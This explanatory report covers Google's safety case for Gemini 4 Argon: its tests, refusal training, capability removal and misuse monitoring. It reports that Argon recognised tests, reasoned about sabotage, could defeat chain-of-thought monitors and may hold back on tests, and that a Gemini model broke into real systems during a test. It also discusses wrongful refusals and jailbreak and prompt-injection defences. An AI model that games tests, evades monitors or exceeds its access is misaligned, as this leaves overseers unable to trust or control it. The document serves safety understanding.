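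Cyber tests may instead be too easy, because models can do much of the work themselves. Slater, whose company sells continuous AI red teaming, told Axios for *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) that his company's agents had beaten every public cyber benchmark within four weeks, and called the benchmarks "totally saturated" and "useless". He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the AI Security Institute also found that models had moved from apprentice-level cyber tasks in 2023 to expert-level ones in 2025.

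Slater wants new tests to use realistic systems and longer attacks, and to record how much effort and money an attack takes. Google's threat model also uses cost, so such tests would be more directly relevant to the CCL than counting solved puzzles.

### Models that recognise a test

Low scores are also less reassuring if the model may have recognised that it was being tested and held back. Evaluation awareness, the ability to tell a test from ordinary use, is a particular concern with Argon.

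Zvi quotes the safety report on a scenario in which Argon could sabotage a piece of software. Argon wrote in its reasoning that doing so would make it "a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It had apparently guessed that researchers might be watching. The episode concerns the model's honesty rather than its knowledge of weapons, but the same awareness could affect a weapons test. Zvi finds mixed evidence on how much this awareness distorted Argon's results.

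To look for signs that Argon has recognised a test or is holding back, Google mainly reads the model's chain of thought, the intermediate steps it writes out before it answers. Google avoids training the model directly against the monitors that read these steps, because that could teach it to hide its intentions instead of changing them.

The check is useful, but according to Zvi, Argon can often defeat this kind of monitoring when it has a reason to, although its performance on hard tasks suffers. Google also could not rule out that Argon is approaching the TCL for stealth and situational awareness, which concerns a model's potential to evade human oversight. The company therefore has to judge Argon's weapons knowledge partly from tests the model may be able to recognise, which is a good reason to treat an ambiguous result as a sign of danger.

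### Late reports, missing details and outside checks

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published the first model card for it about three weeks later, on April 16. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking an international pledge to be open about its safety testing.

In its *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), Google said it would publish one detailed technical report for each model family, with the next to come only after the 2.5 series was generally available. It would also publish separate reports on dangerous capabilities at regular intervals, with one "coming soon". This schedule saves the company from writing a long report on every trial version. But a preview that anyone can use exposes the public to the same misuse as a finished product, so Google should publish the evidence when it releases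 the preview.

Google also began rolling out Argon before publishing its safety post, though to a much smaller group of first users. Help Net Security reported that by October 1 Google was rolling the model out to trusted cyber defenders and had said it would give them a version without cyber guardrails. The safety post, Dragan and Popa's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026), followed on October 13, the same day as the latest update to the model card. Axios reported in July that Google's framework counts restricted releases to trusted partners as low-risk and distinguishes them from public deployment. That is a better defence than the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro, because Google had at least chosen who could use the model.

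Readers have also complained about what the reports leave out. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared several developers' reports with STREAM, a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests. It cited the human expert baselines in the Gemini 2.5 Pro report as an example of where more information would help. A model score of 70% would be more impressive against a 50% average from specialists in the exact subject than against the same average from general biologists working outside their field. The comparison found that developers could fix many of the gaps by copying each other's better practices.

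The Argon report is far longer, but Zvi often could not tell what its scores meant. He also noticed that Google compared Argon with Gemini 3.8 Flash on some measures and Gemini 3.1 Pro on others, so that Argon always scored better. The clearest case was sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter its user. Sycophancy has little to do with misuse, but selective comparison in that chapter is a reason to read the others carefully.

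Google addresses doubts about its own judgement by bringing in outside testers, who can find what the company missed. Google DeepMind reports independent external testing of Argon in each of the three misuse domains, and the company takes part in the US government's voluntary process for testing models before release. Independent replication, in which another team repeats the same test to check the result, would go further. This is difficult here because publishing the questions in a weapons test could help attackers and would let future models learn the answers. Trusted institutes could repeat such tests in private if Google gave them the questions and a version of the model without safeguards.

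In May 2026, a Gemini model entered the systems of three companies during an outside test. Testers of cyber capabilities have to give a model tools and a reason to attack, so a mistake in separating the test from the internet can let the model break into real systems.

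## Training the model to refuse harmful requests

Google's case for releasing Argon depends on its safeguards. One is refusal training, the part of post-training that teaches a model to decline harmful requests. The 2025 paper calls it harmlessness post-training.

### Helpfulness against harmlessness

Developers want a model to be helpful, harmless and honest, but helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes conflict. Shah and colleagues give the example of a user who asks how to make a bomb. Giving instructions would be helpful, but the harmless response is to refuse.

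A model that refused every request would be harmless but useless, so developers focus on training the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones and to reliably refuse the harmful ones. The model can fail at either task. It might mistake a toxicology student for someone planning a poisoning, or it might recognise a dangerous request and still answer it because the user has found a way around its training.

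The first task is hard because whether a request is dangerous often depends on the user's purpose, which the request may not reveal. A hospital's security team and a criminal gang can ask the same question about a software flaw. Better training can't supply information that is missing from the conversation, so a developer has to accept some mistakes and choose which kind to prefer.

### Demonstrations and preference pairs

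The simplest way to make a model refuse harmful requests is to instruct it to do so in the system prompt, the text a developer places before the user's message. Fine-tuning gives better results. Developers train the model on examples of harmless responses to harmful prompts, and include helpful responses to ordinary prompts so that it doesn't learn to refuse everything.

Some of the harmlessness data consists of demonstrations, each of which pairs a harmful request with a response the model should imitate, such as a refusal. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer adjusts the model's weights to make that response more probable after that request.

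The rest consists of preference pairs. Each pair contains two responses to the same request, typically one harmless and one harmful, with the harmless one labeled as better. A pair therefore shows the model what to avoid as well as what to do.

One way to learn from these pairs is reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers typically train a separate reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the main model to produce responses that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, trains the main model directly on the pairs, without a separate reward model.

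### The mathematics of one preference pair

Training works by reducing a loss, a number that measures how far the model is from the desired behaviour. For one preference pair, the DPO loss is:

L = −log σ( β [ log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ) ] )

- **x** is the user's request.
- **y⁺** is the preferred response and **y⁻** the rejected one.
- **π(y|x)** is the probability that the model in training gives response y to request x.
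- **π₀(y|x)** is the same probability for the reference model, a frozen copy of the model from before this stage of training.
- **β** is a positive number that the developer chooses. A higher value keeps the model closer to the reference model.
- **σ** is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.
- **log** is the natural logarithm.

Each fraction compares the current model with its earlier version. The loss falls when the preferred response gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the developer averages the loss over all pairs in the dataset.

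In this example, x is the bomb request, y⁺ is a refusal, y⁻ is a set of instructions, and β is 0.5. The probabilities below are invented and far larger than real ones, since a model is very unlikely to produce any particular long response word for word.

| State of the model | Probability of the refusal | Probability of the instructions | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before DPO | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.69 |
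| Refusal gains, instructions lose | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| Refusal loses, instructions gain | 0.005 | 0.16 | 1.61 |
| Both lose, instructions by more | 0.01 | 0.00125 | 0.22 |

Before DPO, the model and the reference model are identical, so both fractions equal 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. In the second row, the refusal has become four times as likely and the instructions a quarter as likely. The square bracket is then log 4 − log 0.25, or about 2.77. Half of that is 1.39, and σ(1.39) is 0.8, so the loss is −log 0.8, or about 0.22.

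A pair influences training less as the model improves on it. Its influence is proportional to β × (1 − σ), which falls from 0.25 in the first row to 0.1 in the second.

The last row shows a weakness of the method. The refusal has become less likely than at the start, yet the loss is as low as in the second row, because the formula only compares the two responses. The lost probability has gone to responses outside the pair, and some of those could be harmful too. Demonstrations directly raise the probability of a good response, which is one reason to use them as well.

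### How deep the training goes

The probability of a response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the tokens before it. A refusal usually differs from a set of instructions within the first few words. Training can therefore reduce the loss considerably by changing how a response begins, without changing the model's knowledge or most of its behaviour later in the response.

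Jain and colleagues argued in 2023 that fine-tuning only puts a thin "wrapper" around the capabilities a model already has. In 2024, Qi and colleagues found that most of the effect of the safety fine-tuning then in use came from changes to the first few tokens of a response. Shah and colleagues took this work as evidence that post-training has a shallow effect compared with pre-training, and that attackers may easily get past it.

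Qi and colleagues also found that training that extended further into the response could make a model more robust against some common attacks, so the shallowness may be partly due to flaws in the training data. The models in these early studies answered immediately, whereas Argon can reason at length before it replies. This gives it more opportunity to recognise a harmful request, so the older results may not apply to it unchanged.

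A later paper from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* (2026), examined which stage of training makes Gemini behave safely. The team took versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only gone through pre-training and gave them Gemini's usual supervised fine-tuning, but none of the later stages, such as reinforcement learning. It then compared them with the finished models, measuring how often each gave unsafe responses to harmful prompts and how often each refused harmless prompts that looked dangerous.

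The results were so similar that they surprised the team. The experiment suggests that for these two models, reinforcement learning added little to the behaviour the team measured. Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) lists both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as ways to align its models with its content policies.

The experiment does not show how well the safety training withstands attacks, because two models can refuse equally often on ordinary test prompts and still differ in how easily an attacker gets past them. The team also did not separate the effects of fine-tuning and pre-training, as one commenter pointed out. Another commenter suggested that Google might be bad at using reinforcement learning for safety, in which case better methods could still make a difference. The team limits the claim to Gemini and expects it may not hold for future versions.

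### Training against jailbreaks

A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request it was trained to refuse. By 2025, researchers had found many kinds of jailbreak, both by hand and with automated methods. Some jailbreaks developed on open-weight models also worked on closed ones, so keeping a model's weights secret offers only limited protection. Shah and colleagues were particularly concerned by early evidence that one type of jailbreak worked better on larger models, because the problem would then get worse as models improved.

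The basic defence is adversarial training. Developers search for inputs that make the model misbehave, then train it to respond correctly to them. They repeat both steps on the updated model, which may have different weaknesses. Researchers used this method on image classifiers before they applied it to language models.

In 2025, Google DeepMind fine-tuned Gemini to resist prompt injections, which are hidden instructions meant to hijack a model while it reads a web page or an email. The training used a large set of realistic scenarios containing attacks generated by an automated system. The company also found that some defences that worked against fixed attacks were much less effective against attacks that adapted to them. Refusal training faces the same difficulty, because a model that has learned to resist earlier jailbreaks will do well on a test made of them but may still fail against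 new ones.

Researchers have therefore developed methods that depend less on collecting examples of each attack. One is to train the model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which gives some instructions priority over others. If the system prompt forbids something, a user's message should not override the rule. Researchers designed the method to counter prompt injections, and it helps only when the model can tell that two instructions conflict.

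Latent adversarial training keeps the two-step loop but moves the search to the model's activations, the internal numbers that represent the text it has read so far. Developers look for changes to these numbers that would cause harmful behaviour, then train the model to behave well despite them. This search is easier than one through text, because activations can change by tiny amounts in any direction, while text can only change by whole words or characters. But some of the changes may not correspond to anything a user could type, so part of the training may guard against attacks that can't happen.

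Representation rerouting also works on activations. Researchers take a frozen copy of the model and find a direction in its activations that indicates a jailbreak. They then fine-tune a second copy so that its activations no longer resemble that pattern. If this works, the model fails to produce a coherent harmful response even when the wording of the attack is new, so the method comes close to suppressing the capability itself.

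### Why full robustness may be out of reach

Shah and colleagues concede that it might not be possible to make a model completely robust to jailbreaks. They compare jailbreaks to adversarial examples, which are images altered so that a classifier mislabels them. Researchers have written more than 9,000 papers on adversarial examples over a decade, but someone with full access to a classifier can still make them easily.

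Progress on robustness is harder to measure for text. Shah and colleagues cite the security researcher Nicholas Carlini, who observed that it is unclear how to check whether a language model has become robust. Finding words that make an attack work is a difficult search problem, so a failed search could mean that the model is secure or that the search wasn't good enough.

The comparison with images is somewhat pessimistic for a model behind an API. The image results are for attackers who can inspect the classifier's internals, but a Gemini customer has to send each attempt through Google, which may notice the pattern. As long as the weights stay secure, refusal training can be useful even if it only forces an attacker to make more attempts.

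### What Google reports about Gemini

According to Zvi, Google trained Argon with filtered data, supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Zvi considers these methods standard and wanted more detail than Google's trade secrecy allows. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026) describes the same mix of fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, and reports that outside evaluators tested an early version's refusals.

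About two weeks after the restricted launch, Google opened Argon to paying subscribers and developers. The Italian technology site Punto Informatico reported in October 2026 that the model refused dangerous requests in Google's internal evaluations, such as requests to write exploit code or make biological weapons. Google also says Argon blocks more CBRN prompts than earlier models did. That is an improvement if the additional prompts were harmful, but a model that also refused harmless biology questions would block more prompts too.

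Google's model cards include automated tests of safety and unjustified refusals, with results given as percentage-point changes from an earlier model. For safety violations, a lower number is better. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Flash Model Card* reports a 3.1-point improvement in the text safety score, while its *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports a 1.17-point decline. *Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite* and the Gemini 3.1 Pro model card report smaller or similar changes.

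| Model | Compared with | Change in text safety violations | Unjustified refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.1 points | "Low" |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro | +0.10 points | "Low" |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | −1.18 points | −14.41 points |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Gemini 3.6 Flash | +1.17 points | "Low" |

These changes are hard to interpret without the underlying rates. A fall of 3.1 points would eliminate more than three-quarters of a model's violations if the rate started at 4%, but less than a sixth if it started at 20%. The word "low" doesn't specify a rate either. The Flash-Lite figure for refusals is also ambiguous, because Google describes the test as measuring the model's ability to respond to borderline prompts while remaining safe. The drop of 14.41 points could mean that the model refuses less often, which would be an improvement,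 or that it has become worse at handling these prompts.

The safety scores also cover much more than severe harm. Google's policies prohibit medical advice that contradicts the scientific consensus, for example, so a model could improve its overall score without becoming less useful to someone planning an attack. The Argon safety report has separate evaluations of the misuse safeguards for cyber and CBRN requests, which are more relevant to the strategy.

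### Who pays for wrongful refusals

Most people who ask about dangerous subjects have legitimate reasons, so even a fairly accurate model will refuse many more of them than attackers. If 100 of 100,000 alarming questions about biology came from people who intend harm, a model that refused 95% of the harmful questions and 5% of the legitimate ones would refuse 95 harmful questions and 4,995 legitimate ones, so about 98% of its refusals would be mistakes. Cutting the error rate on legitimate questions to 1% would still leave 999 mistaken refusals.

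Security researchers often have to write exploit code to prove that a flaw is real. Argon's refusal training covers that kind of code, so it may block legitimate work. Google has in effect acknowledged this problem by giving its own teams and trusted defenders a version without cyber guardrails. Koray Kavukcuoglu, Google's chief AI architect, said the aim was to let them use the model's "full frontier-level cybersecurity defense capabilities", as quoted in Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Argon is Alphabet’s most advanced model yet*.

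Biologists have a similar problem, since work on vaccines and treatments can require detailed knowledge of dangerous organisms. A biologist who gets a refusal may reword the question and try again, as an attacker would. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers could restrict users who often trigger safety monitors, so a biologist who keeps asking a legitimate question might have their access to the model restricted.

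## Removing dangerous capabilities from the model

Refusal training leaves a model's dangerous knowledge largely intact. Capability suppression is meant to make the model unable to help with dangerous tasks, however the user asks. Shah and colleagues describe three ways to do this: filtering the training data, gradient routing and unlearning.

### What counts as removal

Shah and colleagues set a high standard for complete removal. Restoring the capability should cost about as much as creating it in a model that never had it. As a ratio, this is:

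R = cost of restoring the capability / cost of creating it in a model that never had it

A ratio near 1 means the capability is gone, while a ratio near 0 means the model still has most of it in a hidden form. In this example with invented numbers, creating the capability costs $500,000.

| State of the model | Cost of restoring | R |
|---|---|---|
| Full removal | $480,000 | 0.96 |
| Partial suppression | $100,000 | 0.20 |
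| Mere suppression | $2,000 | 0.004 |

All three models might fail the same exam, so a developer can't tell them apart without trying to restore the capability. Researchers usually fine-tune the model on the removed subject and record how quickly its performance recovers. The ratio they measure may be too high, because an attacker might know a more efficient method.

The absolute cost matters too. If anyone could create the capability for $5,000, even a ratio of 1 would offer little protection.

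### Filtering the training data

The most direct method is to keep the model from learning the capability. Before pre-training, the developer chooses a subject to exclude, labels the training data and removes whatever falls under that subject.

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this on models with 6.9 billion parameters, or weights. They wanted the models to lack certain biological knowledge that stands in for knowledge of weapons. Their filter had up to three steps:

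1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from 24,453 documents on the subject.
2. Software searched every training document for these terms and kept those with fewer than two, which was about 92% of them.
3. A small classifier read the remaining documents and removed those it judged hazardous.

The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. For the main phase of training, the researchers skipped the third step and removed every document the word list had flagged, about 8.4% of the total.

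The researchers measured the result with multiple-choice questions. Always picking the longest answer scored 46% on the original four-option test, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. The filtered models did much worse than an unfiltered one on the remaining questions but showed no noticeable loss in unrelated subjects.

The researchers then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on about 300 million tokens of relevant scientific text. The filtered models substantially resisted this through all 10,000 training steps, while earlier safeguards typically failed within a few hundred. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not many, and that someone able to run 100 steps could cheaply run thousands. They think good training data would be harder to get, since the fairly harmless dataset they used cost its creators more than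 $200,000.

Removing whole documents discards useful text when only a few sentences are dangerous. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) filtered individual tokens instead. They used a classifier to mark unwanted tokens, then either kept those tokens in the text without training the model to predict them or replaced them with a placeholder. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology, using models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

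The researchers' largest filtered model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. With document filtering, the fraction was about one-thirtieth. The filtered model scored around chance on two sets of medical exam questions and did not get noticeably worse at the subjects the researchers wanted to keep. Both kinds of filtering worked better on larger models.

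The factor of 7,000 measures how little medicine the model learned, not how hard it would be to teach it medicine later. Rathi and Radford found token filtering ten times more robust to fine-tuning than a leading unlearning method. They also tested whether a model needs to know a subject to refuse questions about it, and found that models trained with token filtering learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.

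Filtering depends on good labels. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology filter in *Deep Ignorance* caught 98% of the hazardous documents, but 56% of the documents it removed were harmless. A looser filter would keep more harmless documents but also more dangerous ones. A developer who discovers a filtering mistake after pre-training may have to train the model again.

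A model trained on filtered data can still use dangerous information that someone gives it. O'Brien and colleagues found that their filtered models answered biology questions well when the prompt included the relevant passage. An attacker who already has the right passage may not need much help, but a capable model could explain it or combine it with other material.

Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for tendencies. For example, removing toxic text from the training data does not reliably stop a model from producing it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that precise scientific knowledge comes from a small share of documents, while a model can develop a tendency without learning any particular fact. If they are right, filtering should be more useful against biological weapons than against harmful manipulation. Filtering is also hard to use against cyber attacks, because much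 of the necessary skill comes from ordinary programming.

### Confining a capability to one part of the network

Gradient routing lets the model learn from the dangerous data but is meant to confine what it learns to one part of the model, which the developer then deletes. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler et al., 2024) introduced the method.

In its simplest form, a training step changes the weights θ by the rule θ ← θ − ηg. The gradient g gives the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and the learning rate η sets the size of the step. In the version by Shilov and colleagues, the developer first reserves a small part of the network, θ_d, for the dangerous subject. The rest is θ_r. What happens next depends on the label of each example:

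- **Dangerous:** the whole network processes the example, but the developer sets the gradient for θ_r to zero, so only θ_d learns from it.
- **Harmless:** the developer switches θ_d off, so θ_r learns to work without it.
- **Uncertain:** the whole network processes the example and learns from it as usual.

After training, the developer sets θ_d to zero for good.

Like filtering, the method needs labels, but it can tolerate more labelling mistakes. Once θ_d has specialised in the dangerous subject, the network tends to use it for unlabelled examples of that subject too, so most of what the network learns from them is also stored in θ_d. Cloud and colleagues call this absorption.

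Shilov and colleagues measured absorption by trying to remove Spanish from a small model trained on stories in English and Spanish. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the reserved part of the network, the model knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model would learn from 965,000 tokens, so less than 1% of the unlabelled text had in effect leaked into the rest of the network. If they had filtered the training data instead, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text.

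The researchers then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia and removed what it had learned about biology, which made up 3.7% of the text. At any given level of general performance, this model retained less biological information than models trained on filtered data. However, training was less efficient, reducing general performance by as much as wasting about 5% of the computing power would.

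Deleting part of a network can also damage the rest. When Cloud and colleagues removed virology from a model with 700 million parameters, its loss on ordinary text initially rose by 1.94. Brief repair training restored most of its performance. After further training on two biology examples, its loss was still 0.18 above the original level on biology text and 0.03 above it on ordinary text. In 2025, Shah and colleagues were unsure whether the method would significantly harm general capabilities.

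Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues later studied larger models in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026). They added a small removable module for each of several subjects, including virology, cybersecurity and nuclear physics. In models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module had nearly the same effect as filtering its subject out of the training data. As with filtering, the effect on the unwanted subject grew with model size.

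A smaller experiment by Roland and colleagues shows the limits of both methods. They trained models on children's stories and removed certain topics. On one removed topic, the model with deleted modules still performed as well as a model given 61% of the ordinary training, and the model with filtered data matched one given 65%. The other stories had evidently taught the models much of what they needed to handle the removed topic. Similarly, a model may learn enough biology from general textbooks to work out part of what the developer removed.

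These methods require the developer to plan the removal before pre-training. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (2026) proposes a way to move knowledge within a mixture-of-experts model that already has it. Such models contain many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. The developer trains a set of removable experts on dangerous text, and trains the original experts on general text with the removable ones switched off. The hazardous knowledge in the original experts should then decay. This decay is what most needs checking, because knowledge that seems to have disappeared from a trained model often comes back quickly.

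### Unlearning after training

Unlearning also starts with a finished model. The developer supplies one set of examples to forget and another to retain, then adjusts the weights until the model does badly on the first set and well on the second. The labelled examples can amount to less than 0.01% of the pre-training data, so this method requires far fewer resources than the others.

One version simply minimises the loss on the examples to retain minus the loss on the examples to forget:

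L = L_retain − L_forget

One unlearning method gives the model a better training score as it gets worse at the unwanted subject. Another trains it to spread its predictions evenly over all possible tokens on that subject, so that its answers contain no information. A third, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's activations when it processes the unwanted material.

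All three reward the model for failing, but it can fail without losing the knowledge. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this under ideal conditions in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. They trained one small model on English and Korean text and another on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the English-only model until the two gave almost identical outputs, and the bilingual model behaved as if it had forgotten Korean.

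However, when the researchers fine-tuned both models on Korean, the bilingual one relearned it much faster than the English-only one learned it. They also trained a new model, starting from random weights, to imitate the English-only model. This new model learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did, so the bilingual model must have kept traces of Korean in its old weights. An experiment with arithmetic gave the same result.

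The ratio R can be estimated from the Wikipedia experiment by Shilov and colleagues. They removed biology in four ways, then fine-tuned each model until it was as good at biology as an unfiltered one. The strict filter also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science, so the model trained with it comes closest to one that never learned biology. The last column therefore treats the amount of fine-tuning that model needed as the amount needed to create the capability.

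| Method | Biology tokens needed to restore performance | Approximate R |
|---|---|---|
| Unlearning (RMU) | 13 million | 0.14 |
| Filtering biology only | 85 million | 0.92 |
| Gradient routing | 92 million | 1.00 |
| Strict filtering | 92 million | 1.00 |

The figures are for one small model and one unlearning method, and even the strict filter probably missed some biology. But the gap is large and is consistent with what Lee and colleagues found. Shah and colleagues say it is contested whether any unlearning method truly removes knowledge from a model's weights.

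Lee and colleagues also found a way to make unlearning last longer. After unlearning, they trained a new model with random weights to imitate the old one, a process called distillation. The new model copied the useful behaviour but picked up little of the hidden knowledge. Training a new model is expensive, so they also tried damaging the old weights and repairing them through distillation:

θ_new = (1 − α)θ_old + αβN

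Here N is random noise, β sets its strength, and α sets how much of the old weights is removed, from none at 0 to all at 1. A higher α makes the capability harder to restore, but repairing the model then takes more computing power. At its strongest setting, the method was as robust as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60–80% as much computing power.

The results were weaker on Gemma-2-2B, one of Google's open-weight models. The method slowed the relearning of hazardous biology and cyber knowledge, but it also lowered the model's score on a broad knowledge test by an average of 4.88%. Lee and colleagues suspect they did too little repair training, since they used only 0.015% as much text as in pre-training. Developers often distil large models into cheaper ones already, so they could add an unlearning step at little extra cost.

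### The case for partial suppression

Shah and colleagues still value methods that don't completely remove a capability, because making it harder to restore reduces the risk. They see these methods as particularly useful for closed models. A customer who only sends requests to Gemini can't retrain its weights, so they may be unable to recover hidden knowledge even if R is low. A thief who steals the weights would need to do some extra work to recover it. Anyone can retrain a downloadable model, so a low R is much more worrying there.

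*Deep Ignorance* contains some evidence for this view. O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, also called representation rerouting, which developers use against jailbreaks. Attackers without access to the weights found the two about equally hard to defeat. Circuit breaking also stopped models from using hazardous information from a passage they were given, which filtering could not do. Combining the two gave the best overall protection, though no combination withstood the researchers' strongest attack.

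Partial suppression is less reliable when a developer lets customers fine-tune a closed model. O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, so a customer could remove the protection by accident. The same training had no such effect on the filtered models.

### The cost to legitimate users

Shah and colleagues worry that removing a capability may impair beneficial uses too much to be practical. In an experiment, Rathi and Radford used medicine as a harmless substitute for a dangerous subject and succeeded in producing a model that did no better than chance on medical exams. A model with the same gap in virology would be safer in the hands of an attacker but also much less useful to someone developing a vaccine.

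Refusal training is easier to reverse than the removal of a capability. If a model wrongly refuses a biologist, the developer can correct its training or relax the rule for that user. To help the same biologist with a model that never learned the biology, the developer has to teach it the subject or keep a second version for vetted users.

The conflict is even greater in cybersecurity, because attackers and defenders need much the same skills. Removing those skills from Argon would defeat one of the model's main purposes.

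### What Google has disclosed

Google filters training data. Rathi and Radford list Google DeepMind and its Gemma team among the developers that use basic filtering for safety, and Zvi reported that Google used filtered data for Argon. But developers filter out many kinds of unwanted material, so this does not show that Google removes knowledge useful for weapons. O'Brien and colleagues complained in August 2025 that developers who mentioned filtering harmful content, including Google, gave no precise details of what they removed, how much, or how they checked the results.

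It is unclear whether Google has used gradient routing or unlearning in any released Gemini or Gemma model. Shah and colleagues discuss both as research and call complete removal technically "elusive". Google is closely connected to this research through Alexander Matt Turner, a core contributor to the company's 2025 paper and a co-author of *Gradient Routing* and *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*.

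The CBRN tests of Argon were inconclusive, so any filtering of its training data did not give Google a convincing inability safety case.

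## Detecting misuse in conversations and accounts

Gemini 4 Argon may still have dangerous knowledge, and some users will find ways around its refusal training, so Google also monitors how people use its models. Shah and colleagues want monitoring to identify anyone trying to access a dangerous capability and trigger a response that stops them from causing severe harm with it. They warn that detectors may flag too many harmless requests, slow down the model's answers or cost too much to run.

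### What a developer can observe

Shah and colleagues list six kinds of information that could reveal misuse:

- the user's prompt
- the model's first reply, which the developer can check before showing it to the user
- the earlier part of the same conversation
- the user's past conversations
- other users' past conversations
- background information about the user

A question about a software flaw might look like homework until the developer reads an earlier message naming the hospital whose network the user wants to break into. Other users' conversations can also help the developer detect misuse, because the same unusual request from many accounts may come from a single group.

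Developers may still use only some of this information. Longer inputs cost more to process, some detectors can't handle every kind of input, and searching a user's history or background intrudes on their privacy.

### Four kinds of detector

The 2025 paper describes four ways to examine this information. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal activations. A trained classifier is a language model that developers have fine-tuned to estimate the probability of harm. Developers can also prompt a general-purpose language model to judge the conversation, or ask a person to judge it.

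| Detector | Cost and delay | Accuracy | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Very low, because the model has already computed the activations | Limited by its small size, but easy to retrain or make stricter | Nobody has to read the conversation |
| Trained classifier | Somewhat higher, and slower to develop and adjust | Can learn more complex distinctions than a probe | Nobody has to read the conversation |
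| Prompted model | Rises with the size of the model and the length of the text | Smaller, cheaper models make more mistakes | Automated, but may process much of a user's history |
| Human reviewer | Much slower than the others | May be harder to fool than a language model | The most intrusive, especially if the reviewer gets a lot of detail |

A developer's options for responding to misuse depend on how quickly it is detected. A probe is fast enough to stop a reply before the user receives it. A human reviewer often decides after the conversation has ended, which is too late to withhold an answer but may be in time to suspend the account.

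According to Zvi, Google's misuse detectors for Argon include probes, prompted and fine-tuned classifiers, and monitors that read the model's chain of thought. Google also uses simpler tools, such as fixed text patterns and rules like those security analysts write to recognise malware. Punto Informatico describes three real-time layers: Google analyses the request and its context, uses internal components to detect dangerous inputs that look harmless, and monitors the model's reasoning so that it can interrupt a problematic conversation.

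### What follows a detection

When a detector flags misuse, the developer's simplest response is to end the conversation. The developer can also block the model's reply or replace it with a standard refusal. But if the detector was wrong, an innocent user loses a useful answer.

Softer responses reduce this problem. The developer can insert an instruction suggesting that the model should probably refuse, or have a language model remove the harmful parts of the reply. The inserted instruction still lets the model answer if the request turns out to be harmless.

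The developer can also switch the conversation to a weaker model that is less able to help with an attack, then collect more information about what malicious users want. Shah and colleagues note that this makes sense only if the weaker model can't enable large-scale harm and the users don't react to the switch. For repeated or serious violations, the developer can restrict or suspend the account.

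### Google DeepMind's probes for Gemini

Checking every conversation with a second language model of similar ability could double the cost of running the service. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to get similar accuracy from probes, which they trained to recognise requests for help with cyber attacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The researchers collected activations from a layer halfway through the model and trained the probes on 3,175 labelled examples. All the examples were fairly short, but Gemini accepts prompts of about a million tokens. Probes that worked well on short prompts often failed on long ones.

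A basic probe gives every token a score and takes the average. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 10-token harmful request scores 4 per token and sits in 900,000 tokens of harmless code that score −1 each. The average is almost exactly −1, so a probe that flags averages above 0 misses the attack. Using the highest token score instead would catch it, but would also flag a harmless prompt in which a single token scored 4.

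The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected for further experiments uses short windows of text. For the 10 tokens ending at position t, it computes a weighted average:

v̄ₜ = Σ αⱼvⱼ / Σ αⱼ

Here vⱼ is the score of token j, and αⱼ is a learned weight for how much the token counts. The prompt's score is the highest average over all windows. With equal weights, the harmful request in the example scores 4 and the stray token's window scores (4 − 9) / 10 = −0.5, so the probe flags the attack but not the stray token. The real probe combines ten sets of learned weights and scores.

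The researchers compared this probe with a basic averaging probe and with Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they prompted to classify the same requests.

| Test | Averaging probe | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| False alarms on ordinary coding prompts | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| False alarms on harmless security questions | 11.41% | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| False alarms on very long harmless prompts | 0.5% | 1.23% | 0.7% |
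| Short attacks missed | 13.69% | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Attacks in very long prompts missed | 99.13% | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 63.32% | 26.25% | 13.51% |
| Overall weighted error | 6.18% | 2.64% | 2.04% |

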